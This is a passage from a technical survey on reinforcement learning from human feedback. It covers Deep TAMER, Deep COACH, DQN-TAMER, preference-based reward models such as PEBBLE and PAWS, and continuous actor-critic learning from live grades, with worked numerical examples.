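The Gaussian features that worked for the car spread each judgement to nearby states, so they need a useful measure of distance. Pixel distances between images are misleading. When a bowling ball moves by its own width, the only pixels that change are those it left and those it now covers. Moving the ball across the whole screen changes the same number of pixels by the same amount, so both new frames are equally far from the old one, and a judgement of the old frame would spread equally to both.

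A linear model with one weight per pixel fails for the same reason as a linear model of the car's raw position, velocity and force. If the bowler should release the ball when level with the last standing pin, the model can score the bowler's position and the pin's position separately, but it can't score whether the two match.

A designer could write code that finds the bowler and the pin and computes the distance between them, but the next game would need new code. A neural network can learn a feature like this distance if it has enough examples. The network in Deep TAMER has about 78,000 weights, and a trainer gives it roughly 1,000 signals. With so few signals, a network can fit them all and still predict badly for new frames.

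A rating of good or bad also doesn't show which pixels mattered. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) had trainers mark the relevant objects as well as judge the action. Their program blurred the rest of the image in various ways and trained the network to give the same output for every version. On five tasks with image input, this reduced the number of human signals needed by over 30%.

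### Deep TAMER: compress first, then learn from the trainer

Warnell and colleagues split the network into an encoder f, which reduces the image to 100 numbers, and a small head z, which predicts the feedback from them:

Ĥ(s, a) = z(f(s), a)

The designers train the encoder, f, before the human trainer gives any feedback. A program plays the game at random and collects frames. A second network, the decoder g, reconstructs each state s from the encoder's 100 numbers. The two networks form an autoencoder, and training adjusts both to minimise the squared reconstruction error, ‖s − g(f(s))‖². This stage needs no human judgement, so collecting frames takes only computing time. The designers then discard the decoder and freeze the encoder's 76,035 weights.

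The trainer's signals then adjust only the head, which has two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions. The head has about 2,000 weights, which is still around two for every signal but far fewer than 78,000.

An encoder trained to reconstruct frames may lose details needed to predict feedback. If a ball covers 20 of a frame's 25,600 pixels, less than 0.1% of the picture, omitting it would add little to the squared error. Bowling suits the method because its background never changes. The decoder can learn it once, which leaves the 100 numbers free to describe the bowler, the ball and the pins. In a game with moving scenery, the encoder might use them to describe the scenery instead. Random play must also include the situations that matter later, since the frozen encoder can't adapt to new ones.

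The agent stores each signal in a feedback replay buffer so that it can reuse it, along with every recent state and action the signal might refer to. It updates the head as soon as a signal arrives, so that the trainer sees an effect, and also every ten time steps, using signals drawn at random from the buffer. Trainers gave about one signal per 25 steps, so in 100 steps the agent made about four updates from new signals and ten from stored ones.

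The buffer keeps every signal, so early signals are replayed more often than later ones, although TAMER's designers had wanted recent signals to count more. At these rates, a signal from the end of the first minute fills each place in a training batch about seven times before a 15-minute session ends, while one from the tenth minute fills it only once.

### One label for every step in the window

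Like TAMER, Deep TAMER weights recent steps by the probability that the trainer was reacting to them, but it uses these weights differently. Knox and Stone had compared the signal with the weighted sum of the predictions for the whole window. Deep TAMER compares the signal with each prediction separately and weights the squared errors:

TAMER: (h − Σ wᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ))²

Deep TAMER: Σ wᵢ (h − Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ))²

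Suppose the window contains only two steps, a wait and then a throw, each weighted 0.5. After earlier signals, the predictions are 0.2 for the wait and 1.8 for the throw, and the trainer now sends +1.

| Loss | Value | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | (1 − 0.5 · 0.2 − 0.5 · 1.8)² = 0 | Leaves both predictions alone |
| Deep TAMER | 0.5 · 0.8² + 0.5 · 0.8² = 0.64 | Raises the wait and lowers the throw, both towards 1 |

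TAMER's loss lets the agent attribute the praise mainly to the throw, whereas under Deep TAMER's loss the same signal weakens the distinction between the throw and other actions, and only other signals can restore it. If the model is flexible enough, its prediction for a state and action converges to the weighted average of all the signals that followed. A wait that comes before three praised throws and one criticised throw therefore gets a prediction of 0.5, even if the trainer has no opinion about waiting.

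Warnell and colleagues expected their loss to better reflect the idea that a signal applies to individual actions. It also gives the network a specific target for each step, which a loss on the weighted sum of predictions does not, because many combinations of predictions have the same sum. They did not compare the two losses using the same network.

### Nine trainers and a bowling game

In Bowling, the player moves up or down, releases the ball, and can then make it spin once on its way to the pins. The maximum score in this version is 270. The game was hard for deep reinforcement learning at the time, partly because the player doesn't receive the points for a strike (knocking down all the pins with one ball) until the end of the next turn.

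Nine people first played two games and practised giving feedback for ten minutes. Each then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, or about 18,000 time steps. After seven minutes, the agents' average score was higher than the trainers' own. By the end, it was also higher than a professional game tester's average of about 150 points. All nine agents at least matched their trainers, and six played better. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of around 180 for Deep TAMER.

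Another nine people trained linear TAMER agents on the same pixels, and these agents learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. This result doesn't isolate the benefit of the neural network, because the linear agents also lacked the pre-trained encoder, the replay buffer and the new loss. A linear model trained on the encoder's 100 numbers would have been a more informative comparison.

Two deep reinforcement learning methods, Double DQN and A3C, also failed within 15 minutes. Published scores for such methods after days of training were between 35 and 70. However, they had to learn to interpret the screen from scratch, while Deep TAMER's 15 minutes exclude the encoder's training. Deep TAMER soon lost its lead in score, and its remaining advantage is how little play it needed. *Agent57* (2020) reports Bowling scores of 251 for Agent57 and 260 for MuZero, neither of which had a trainer. *Human-level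 Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports 262 after 200 million frames.

Agents learned clearly better when the assumed delay between action and feedback had a uniform density from about 0.2 or 0.3 to 4 seconds than when it had the gamma distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested. Eight other people tested the gamma distribution. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, so their signals came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The uniform density puts more than half its weight on that period, while the gamma distribution puts less than 1% there.

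These trainers were therefore rating results instead of looking ahead, which weakens the argument for myopic learning. In Bowling, the consequences of a throw appear within four seconds, so a wide window can connect them to it. If the outcome took a minute, the window would have to cover 1,200 steps, and nearly all of them would receive a label unrelated to them.

Warnell and colleagues chose every setting except the delay by intuition, without tuning, because human training data is expensive. They tested a single game with four actions, and experimenters supervised every session. The learning curves were noisy. Xiao and colleagues found a similar weakness in their feedback network for Bowling, which they trained on judgements of recorded play and combined with the game's score. With a single output head for each kind of judgement, the agent scored below the human expert on average and its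 results varied widely. With ten heads, each trained on a different random sample of the feedback, it scored best and varied least. The performance of a single network fitted to a few hundred signals evidently depends a good deal on chance.

### Deep COACH: replaying feedback to an actor

COACH treats the trainer's signal as an advantage and uses it to adjust the policy directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduces Deep COACH, which represents the policy with a neural network. As in Deep TAMER, a fixed autoencoder, trained beforehand on frames from random play (10,000 for Deep COACH), reduces each image to 100 numbers. The trainable part of the network has two layers of at most 30 units and outputs a probability for each action.

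The agent also replays feedback. Each stored item is a window of up to ten steps that ends with a signal, and the agent draws 16 windows at every time step. Over 500 steps, that makes nearly 8,000 draws from fewer than 100 signals, or about 80 per signal. This is risky for COACH because its update assumes that the trainer was judging the current policy, while most replayed signals refer to an older one.

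To correct for this, the agent stores the probability p that the old policy assigned to each action, and multiplies the usual update by the ratio π(a|s)/p. Suppose the trainer punished a left turn when its probability was 0.5, and that probability has since fallen to 0.05. The ratio is 0.1, so a replay of the punishment has a tenth of its former weight. Without the ratio, each replay would push the action down almost as strongly as before, however unlikely it had become. Eighty replays of one punishment could then reduce the action's probability almost to zero, even though the trainer might want it later.

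To counter the same danger, the agent also receives a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. If three actions have probabilities 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the network's outputs have to change by about 0.09 to put the second action ahead of the first. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, they have to change by 4.6, about 50 times as much. A policy that stays nearly even therefore responds visibly to one or two signals, which matters because a trainer who sees no response may give up.

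A policy that gives every action nearly the same probability would normally behave almost at random, which is hard for a trainer to judge. Deep COACH avoids this by always taking the most probable action, but the probability ratio is derived for actions drawn at random from the policy. Arumugam and colleagues accepted this mismatch because they considered understandable behaviour more important.

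The researchers tested Deep COACH in the three-dimensional game Minecraft, slowed down to give trainers time to react. The agent saw colour images and could go forward, turn left or turn right. Two of the researchers did all the training. In the first task the agent had to find a gold block in a room, and in the second it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge. Deep COACH learned both in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 feedback signals.

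Deep TAMER, with the same encoder, also learned to find the block within a few episodes, though it needed many signals before its behaviour began to change. On the second task it kept stopping, and sometimes alternated endlessly between turning left and turning right. The researchers attributed this to overlapping credit windows. When a left turn and then a right turn fall within the same window, Deep TAMER's loss gives them the same label. Deep COACH credits the two turns differently, because its eligibility trace gives the earlier one only 35% of the later one's weight. Both agents sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH almost always recovered, but some Deep TAMER agents never did.

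The original COACH, with a linear policy on the encoder's features, failed to find the block in some episodes. It sometimes repeated a single action, and feedback could not change this. Good features alone were not enough, although the linear agent also lacked replay and the entropy bonus. Each method was run five times on the first task and three times on the second. The trainers had designed Deep COACH and tuned the settings informally.

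Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, later tested Deep COACH with a scripted teacher that compared each action with an expert policy and gave wrong feedback at a fixed rate. On a pole-balancing task with unlimited feedback, the agent still learned when 40% of the signals were wrong. The average signal then has the right sign but only a fifth of the size it would have without errors, so the errors cancel out over many signals. When feedback was limited, Deep COACH could fail to learn. A human trainer's hundred signals count as limited feedback, and the Minecraft trainers were unusually well informed.

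### DQN-TAMER: a second network for the task's own reward

An agent that learns only from a trainer stops improving when the trainer leaves. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, therefore added a second network that learns action values Q̂ from the environment reward. It uses DQN, short for deep Q-network, which trains on stored experience and, like DDPG, computes its targets from an older copy of the network. A separate Ĥ learns from the trainer as in Deep TAMER. The agent takes the action with the largest value of

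α_q Q̂(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

This is Knox and Stone's action biasing, which keeps the trainer's approval out of the bootstrapped targets. Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves in about 6,900 steps. This decay doesn't depend on how well the agent is doing. If each of the first seven episodes runs to the 1,000-step limit, the trainer's influence will already have halved.

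Arakawa and colleagues tested the method on an 8 × 8 maze and on a taxi task in which the agent has to fetch a passenger and then deliver them. A program played the trainer and sent +1 when the agent moved closer to its current target and −1 otherwise. The researchers then made this trainer less convenient, averaging over 30 runs per setting after trimming extreme results:

- With signals up to two steps late, an agent that simply added feedback to the reward did no better than one without a trainer. When signals were immediate, the same method had helped.
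- With fewer signals, every method got worse, Deep TAMER most of all.
- When the trainer left after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the environment reward.

DQN-TAMER did best throughout. However, it also learned from the task's reward, which Deep TAMER did not use, and *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) points out that the method only applies where the task provides one. According to the same survey, the simulated signals are unlikely to represent those of real people, who approve too readily and change their standards. The program's feedback is also based only on the immediate move, which is a problem in a maze with walls, where the right move sometimes leads away from the goal.

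The agent in these experiments received its coordinates or the contents of the eight surrounding squares, so the experiments did not test learning from images either. Each network had a single hidden layer of 100 units.

In a demonstration with a real person, a small robot car learned to get through a physical maze from the trainer's facial expressions. Another neural network classified the expressions from camera images. A happy face counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. The classifier confused approval with disapproval about 15% of the time, but the car still learned the route. The researchers published a video of the demonstration but no comparison with other methods.

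### The list of actions remains

Deep TAMER and Deep COACH showed that a trainer can take only minutes to teach an agent to act from image input. In all three methods, the agent still chooses from a short list of actions, and the designs rely on that restriction.

Deep TAMER's network has one output for each action, so a single pass yields every prediction the agent needs to compare. For the seven-joint arm with 11 levels per joint, the last layer alone would have about 330 million weights. The action could instead be an input to the network, but then the agent has to search for the best action at every step. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) later used an actor for this search. DQN-TAMER has the same difficulty both when it chooses an action and when it computes DQN's targets, which require the highest Q̂ in the next state.

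COACH's update also suits a Gaussian actor, which makes Deep COACH look easier to extend, but such an actor conflicts with the rule of always taking the most probable action. The most probable action of a Gaussian is its mean μ, and the update of the mean is proportional to a − μ, where a is the action taken. Under this rule the difference is always zero, so the trainer's feedback cannot move the mean. To learn a continuous force, the agent would have to vary its actions at random again, and the trainer would have to judge behaviour that Deep COACH's designers had considered too erratic to rate.

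## Reward models learned from comparisons of behaviour, 2017 to 2026

A trainer can judge recordings of an agent's behaviour instead of grading it live. The agent practises alone, a program cuts short clips from the practice, and the trainer picks the better of two clips. The agent fits a reward function r̂(s, a) to these choices and then maximises it by ordinary reinforcement learning, which can use existing actor-critic methods for continuous actions. The trainer doesn't have to give numerical scores or know details of the action space, such as how many joints a robot has.

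### From a choice to a reward function

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this approach up to neural networks and simulated robots. They assumed that a clip's appeal is the sum of its steps' rewards, R = Σ r̂(s, a), and that the trainer prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

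This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win. To fit r̂, the agent minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the trainer's answers:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)]

Here (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the trainer chose clip 1, (0, 1) for clip 2 and (½, ½) for a tie. If the trainer can't compare the clips, the program discards the pair.

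Suppose a trainer compares two clips of the car in the valley, each three steps long. The model predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 for clip 1 and 0.4, −0.1 and 0 for clip 2. The sums are 0.8 and 0.3, which give a probability P(1 ≻ 2) of 0.62 that the trainer prefers clip 1. The loss is 0.47 if the trainer picks clip 1 and 0.97 if the trainer picks clip 2. In the second case, the slope of the loss with respect to each predicted reward is 0.62 in size. If the six predictions are treated as separate numbers, a gradient step with step size 0.1 raises every reward in clip 2 by 0.062 and lowers every reward in clip 1 by the same amount. The sums become 0.61 for clip 1 and 0.49 for clip 2, and the predicted probability of the trainer's choice rises from 0.38 to 0.47.

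### What the choices leave undetermined

Adding 10 to every reward in the example changes the sums to 30.8 and 30.3. The difference is still 0.5, so the predicted choice is the same. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine a constant that the model adds to the reward at every step.

Adding a constant to the reward is harmless if all episodes last equally long. In a task that ends at the goal, a positive constant encourages the agent to delay and a negative one encourages it to finish. Generous approval from trainers similarly kept Knox and Stone's far-sighted agents away from the goal. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks. A simulated robot that fell over carried on, and the agent had to learn from the comparisons that the true reward penalised falling. They did this because an early ending reveals information about the task,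 but removing variable-length episodes also removes the problem of the constant.

The size of the learned rewards depends on how consistent the designer assumes the trainer is. A more general version of the formula multiplies R₁ − R₂ by a constant β, which is large for a trainer who nearly always picks the better clip. If a trainer prefers one clip to another 73% of the time, the fitted difference in reward is 1 with β = 1 and 0.1 with β = 10. The choices determine only the product of β and the difference in reward, so a careless trainer and one who sees little difference between the clips can produce the same choices. If the trainer is perfectly consistent, the fit may never converge, because doubling all the rewards always reduces the loss. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights and rescaled the predictions to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling doesn't change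 which policy earns the most reward, but it changes the size of the actor's updates and the weight of an exploration bonus relative to the reward.

A comparison also doesn't determine how a clip's total reward is divided among its steps. For a three-step clip, rewards of 0.8, 0 and 0 predict the same choice as 0, 0 and 0.8. TAMER's loss likewise left the division within its credit window undetermined. Other comparisons can narrow down the division if they contain similar steps in different combinations. Otherwise, it depends on how the network generalises.

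### Seven hundred comparisons for a simulated robot

The main test for continuous actions used eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, from balancing a pendulum to running on four legs. For most tasks, contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm compared clips of behaviour, each 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 time steps) long. Each answer took them three to five seconds, so 700 comparisons took between 35 minutes and an hour.

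The agent practised while the trainer gave feedback and the reward model learned. The team trained the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy, and used a discount factor of 0.995. They preferred policy-gradient methods because the reward function kept changing during training.

Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward networks, each to its own random resample of the comparisons, then normalised and averaged their outputs. To choose which pairs of behaviours to show the trainer, the program drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those for which the three networks' predictions of the trainer's answer varied most. In some tasks this method worked less well than picking pairs at random.

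To compare human answers with simulated ones, the team also had a program answer according to the true reward. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched TRPO agents that received the true reward directly, though their learning was less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually leads to success. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On the four-legged task, however, human answers led to significantly better results than simulated ones, apparently because people had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright.

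The human results come from one run per task, whereas the simulated ones average five. The contractors applied written criteria, such as which robot's centre moved further to the right, so these runs are weak evidence about goals that are hard to put into words. To test such a goal, the researchers themselves taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

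The team also removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated answers:

- When all comparisons came from the start of training, performance was poor. The first clips show an untrained robot flailing, and the model has no examples of the states that a better policy reaches. In the video game Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.
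- When the trainer compared single frames instead of clips, the agents learned much less from the same number of answers. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame.
- When the model learned from each clip's exact total reward, by squared error, it did much worse on the robot tasks than when it learned from comparisons.

The last result is surprising, since an exact score contains more information than a choice between two clips. The researchers suspected that the regression was difficult because the rewards varied widely in size. The scores contained no human error, so this experiment isn't evidence that people grade badly.

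The main experiments drew a quarter of the comparisons from the untrained policy and spread the rest over training at a falling rate, to keep the reward model accurate for the agent's current behaviour. Later methods returned to the problem of policies that exploit errors in a learned reward.

### Stored rewards go out of date

TRPO can handle a changing reward function partly because it learns from fresh experience and then discards it, but this requires a lot of interaction with the environment. Off-policy methods such as soft actor-critic (SAC), which favours policies with high entropy, reuse steps from a replay buffer. Each stored step consists of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. If the reward function is learned, the stored rewards become outdated as the function changes.

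Suppose the reward model first gave a push a reward of 0.8, then gives it −0.2 after training on further comparisons. If three quarters of the buffer's examples of this push date from before the change, the critic learns from an average reward of 0.55, which is 0.75 higher than the current one. Bootstrapping adds up this error over future steps. If the car can go on making such pushes indefinitely, then with a discount factor of 0.99 an error of 0.75 per step becomes an error of 75 in the estimated value.

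*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) fixed this by relabelling. Whenever the reward model changes, the agent recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer. This takes computing time but no further practice or answers from the trainer. It works because a change in the reward model doesn't affect the rest of a stored step, such as the position a push led to. Deep COACH could not do the same with its replayed feedback, because it had no model from which to compute a new judgement. Relabelling doesn't alter the trainer's own choices, so it doesn't help if the trainer has since changed their mind.

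PEBBLE also addresses the problem that the robot only flails in the first few clips. Before the trainer compares any clips, the agent learns from a reward equal to the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state it has visited. This reward encourages it to visit unfamiliar states, so the first clips differ in ways a trainer can see. On simulated walking and manipulation tasks, agents that learned from simulated comparisons could match SAC agents trained on the true reward. People taught simulated robots new behaviours with 50 to 200 comparisons.

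### Trainers who make mistakes

Most of these results rely on a simulated trainer who never errs. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated trainers with one fault each and tested them on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One trainer gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another follows the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, so it errs more often when the clips' total rewards are closer. If the true reward differs by 0.02 per step, two 50-step clips differ by 1 in total, and this trainer picks the worse one 27% of the time. If the reward differs by 0.1 per step, it errs less than 1% of the time. A short-sighted trainer multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it, so the last ten of 50 steps carry about 65% of the weight. Of the other two trainers, one calls near-ties equal and the other skips pairs in which neither clip is good.

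Over ten runs per setting, PEBBLE outperformed a version of Christiano and colleagues' method on most tasks, with the largest gains on the robot arm. Both methods often did badly when the trainer gave wrong answers of either kind. Ties and skipped questions did not cause this problem, and on the four-legged walking task they led to better results than a perfect answer to every question. One plausible reason is that a forced choice between two nearly equal clips pushes their predicted rewards apart, while a tie keeps them close. Trainers may therefore teach more when they can answer "equal" or skip a question than when they must always choose.

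Lee and colleagues also tried to make PEBBLE tolerate errors by softening the labels, replacing (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05), and gained little. They described this as following Christiano and colleagues, but the original correction is different. It assumes that the trainer answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability becomes 0.9 · P + 0.05. The two behave very differently when a trainer presses the wrong key. Suppose the model rightly favours one clip by 5 and the trainer picks the other:

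| Loss | Pull on the predicted difference |
|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.99 |
| Softened labels | 0.94 |
| 10% random answers built into the prediction | 0.11 |

When a trainer's answer contradicts a confident prediction, the original correction gives that answer little weight, while softened labels give it almost full weight. The disappointing result, which came from one walking task with 500 comparisons, is therefore not evidence against the original method. Giving such answers little weight also has a drawback, because a confident model may be wrong and the trainer right.

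The robot-arm experiments in B-Pref allowed up to 20,000 comparisons, which would take a person between 17 and 28 hours at the contractors' pace. On the four-legged task, asking about pairs where the model was uncertain produced better agents than asking about random pairs, even though more of the answers were ties. Later work on noisy preferences, including *RIME* (2024), has used the same kinds of simulated trainer.

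### Judging whole clips, 2026

PEBBLE's trainer judges whole clips, but its critic learns from the predicted reward of single steps, which the comparisons don't determine. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that this mismatch is a main limit on such methods. Their agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never uses the prediction for a single step on its own. It fits an advantage function to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, adds up the advantages over each clip τ to get A(τ), and then imitates the recorded actions, giving every step in a clip the same weight:

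w(τ) = exp(A(τ)/λ)

With a small λ, the agent learns mostly from a few excellent clips, while a large λ makes it imitate good and bad clips alike. The designer sets λ by choosing a target for the effective number of clips, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each clip. For example, when λ is 1, four clips with advantages of 2, 0, 0 and 0 have weights of 7.4, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an effective number of 1.9. On the robot-arm tasks, the target was 10% of the data.

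The table gives average success rates on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with a program choosing between 64-step clips.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all recorded behaviour equally | 46% | 57% |
| Preference Transformer, the best earlier method tested | 50% | 74% |
| PAWS's advantage function, used to weight single steps | 40% | 67% |
| PAWS, weighting whole clips | 51% | 78% |

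With 50 comparisons, weighting single steps worked worse than ignoring the comparisons. The two PAWS variants use the same kind of advantage function, so the difference in their results comes from how the agent applies it. A trainer's choice contains usable information about a whole clip, but that information becomes misleading when the agent divides it among the clip's steps.

Ten people who were not authors then compared 50 pairs each for two of the tasks. Depending on the network, PAWS agents pressed a button in 56% or 57% of attempts and opened a door in 82% or 86%. Preference Transformer reached 55% and 77%, so PAWS had a clear advantage only on the door. The recordings also suit PAWS, because each clip came from one of four policies of different skill and its actions were therefore of fairly even quality. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for single steps to do better when a clip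 mixes good and bad actions. They tested only in simulation.

PAWS collects all its comparisons in advance, an approach that had worked badly in 2017. The earlier agents could go wherever the predicted reward was highest, including states that no clip had shown, whereas a PAWS agent imitates recorded actions and so stays near behaviour that the trainer could have judged. It also needs neither bootstrapping nor a search over continuous actions, but it is unlikely to discover an action much better than those in the recordings.

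Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used a real Franka robot arm in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. The policy controls the arm by setting joint velocities from two camera views. The four physical tasks included folding shorts and setting a table. When a trainer compares two recordings of a long task, the robot may be faster in one and more careful in the other, and it is not obvious which is better. If half the trainers choose speed and half choose care, the Bradley-Terry model gives both recordings the same reward, and the agent learns about neither quality.

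In this method, trainers name the qualities they want to compare, such as "speed" or "safety", and choose the better of two recordings on each quality. A single network takes the name of a quality as an input and predicts a reward for it, and is trained with a Bradley-Terry loss for every quality. The policy then learns to reproduce each recording given the network's scores for it, and at test time the user asks for high scores. Across the four physical tasks and two simulated ones, the method beat those based on success labels or single overall preferences by 38 percentage points. In one simulated task, the recordings showed fast placements on a left peg and slow ones on a right peg, and the policy could combine the two into a fast placement on the right. However, trainers have to give several answers per pair and watch full recordings instead of 1.5-second clips.

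A trainer who takes over a robot's controls also expresses a preference. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) derives preferences from such interventions, uses them to correct an actor-critic agent, and tests the agent on five physical tasks. Unlike people who choose between clips, these trainers must be able to operate the robot.

### Comparisons or real-time grades

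Comparisons are usually favoured because people find them easier to give. Christiano and colleagues (2017) reported that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them, especially on continuous control tasks. But in a user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants generally didn't find it difficult to rate recorded behaviour, and agents learned continuous control from their ratings almost as well as from simulated ones. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings and comparisons for 10,000 segments per task and found that models trained on ratings could be competitive with those trained on comparisons. They used a scale from 1 to 10, which avoids the widely varying scores that had caused problems in the 2017 experiment. A rating on that scale can also carry up to 3.3 bits of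 information, compared with at most one bit for a choice between two clips. These results weaken the 2017 case for comparisons, but the ratings were of recordings, without the time pressure of grading a moving robot.

How hard it is to compare two clips also depends on the pair. Clips from the same policy often look alike. *DAPPER* (2025) trains several policies to get more varied clips and uses past "can't tell" answers to learn which pairs people can distinguish. It needed fewer questions than earlier methods on a simulated legged robot. *CRED* (2026) reports a user study with six comparisons per task, in which participants found better-chosen pairs easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding.

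Comparisons remove the problem of delay, because an answer about two clips refers to those clips even if the trainer takes a minute to think. However, they do not necessarily assign credit more precisely. TAMER's window for the car covered three or four steps, while a clip in the 2017 experiments covered 15 to 60.

How far ahead the trainer and the agent look also matters in the car example. At 0.15 seconds per step, a 1.5-second clip contains ten of the roughly 120 steps to the goal. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what happened in the clip. A trainer who does this will prefer a car moving right to one reversing up the left slope, so the reward model will favour moving right. A myopic agent would then get stuck, but an agent that adds up future reward can still learn to reverse first if it explores enough. If the trainer looks ahead and prefers the reversing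 car, the preference already reflects future reward, and an agent that sums the predicted rewards counts that future reward twice. For this reason, Taranovic and colleagues fit an advantage, citing research that found it describes people's choices better than summed reward does.

Learning from clips also requires a system to record, store and replay behaviour, and the trainer can judge only what the recording shows. Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty for large joint torques from their robot tasks because torque is invisible on video. A trainer comparing clips also doesn't see the agent respond to each answer, whereas a live trainer can notice a misunderstanding within seconds and correct it. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) has the trainer grade behaviour in real time, then converts the grades into comparisons.

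Live grading and comparisons differ most in how the trainer's time grows with the difficulty of the task. Live grading took 15 minutes in Deep TAMER's bowling game, less time than the 700 comparisons for a simulated robot. But a live trainer has to be present while the agent practises, and the simulated robots practised for far longer than anyone could watch, so their trainers saw less than 1% of it. Comparisons save the most time in simulation, because a physical arm has to make every movement in real time and someone usually has to reset the task, for example by putting the shorts back on the table.

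## Deep actor-critic learning from real-time feedback, 2022 to 2024

In 2019, the neural methods that learned from live grades still chose from short lists of actions. Between 2022 and 2024, two groups gave such agents a continuous actor, a network A(s) that takes the state and outputs the action. Researchers at Tufts University built the method CAIR, and a group at Duke University built the research platform CREW and the training method GUIDE.

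### The gradient through Ĥ

For CREW, Zhang, Ji and Chen made the action an input of Deep TAMER's Ĥ and added an actor to find actions with high Ĥ values. They called this continuous Deep TAMER, or c-Deep TAMER.

The critic is Ĥ itself, and the agent fits it by regression on the trainer's signals. The actor's weights θ then change so as to raise the predicted feedback for the actor's own output, Ĥ(s, A(s)). By the chain rule, the direction of steepest increase is

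∇θ Ĥ(s, A(s)) = ∂Ĥ/∂a · ∇θ A(s)

where the slope ∂Ĥ/∂a is taken at a = A(s). This slope measures how the predicted feedback changes with the action, and ∇θ A(s) how the action changes with the weights. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent computes A(s), adds a little random noise and carries out the result.
2. When a signal h arrives, the agent attaches it to every step in the credit window, which runs from 0.2 to 4 seconds back in CREW's bowling game and from 0.2 to 1 second back in its other tasks.
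3. The critic takes one gradient step to reduce the error between Ĥ(s, a) and h.
4. The actor takes one step along ∇θ Ĥ(s, A(s)).
5. At regular intervals, both networks repeat their steps on a random batch of stored examples.

Suppose that the trainer's approval of a force a is again H = 1 − (a − 0.6)². The critic's model has the same form, Ĥ = 1 − (a − b)², but its estimate of the best force, b, is 0.4. The actor outputs 0.2, the noise adds 0.1, and the trainer gives the resulting force of 0.3 a grade of 0.91. The critic had predicted 0.99, so the error is −0.08. With a step size of 0.5, b changes by 0.5 · (−0.08) · 2(0.3 − 0.4) = 0.008, to 0.408. The slope of Ĥ at the actor's output is now −2(0.2 − 0.408) = 0.416, so an actor with a step size of 0.1 raises its force from 0.2 to about 0.242. If b were already correct, the slope would be 0.8 and the force would rise to 0.28. Ten such steps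 would bring it to about 0.56.

For the same approval curve, the 2011 Gaussian actor's slope estimates varied widely around the true value, whereas differentiating a correct Ĥ gives the true value every time. For a seven-joint arm, one backward pass through the network gives seven slopes, each an estimated "more" or "less" for one joint. A trainer who gives corrections has to work out these directions themselves.

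The actor and critic updates have to stay separate. CREW's *Algorithm Example* writes the objective as a single sum, the critic's error minus the predicted feedback. If the critic minimised the whole sum with a squared error, its prediction for the actor's current action would settle 0.5 above the trainer's grade. In the published algorithm, each network minimises only its own term.

### Right values can hide a wrong slope

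Regression makes the values of Ĥ accurate, but the actor uses its slope, which can still be wrong. Suppose that Ĥ = H + 0.02 · sin(50a), which adds small ripples to H but is never off by more than 0.02. At a force of 0.2, Ĥ predicts 0.83 instead of 0.84, but its slope is −0.04 instead of 0.8. The actor therefore moves away from the best force and, with small enough steps, stops near 0.18. The ripples would not affect an agent that only compares full left, coasting and full right, because they are too small to change the ranking of the three.

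Noise in the actor's actions lets the critic estimate the slope, because without it every grade in a given state would refer to the same action. But the estimate improves slowly. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the trainer can only press +1 or −1, with presses that average H. After 100 presses in the same state, the estimated slope at an action of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.54, compared with a true slope of 0.8. If the trainer could give grades on a continuous scale, with a typical error of 0.1, about four grades would be as informative. More noise would also make the estimate improve faster, but the trainer would then have to judge more erratic behaviour.

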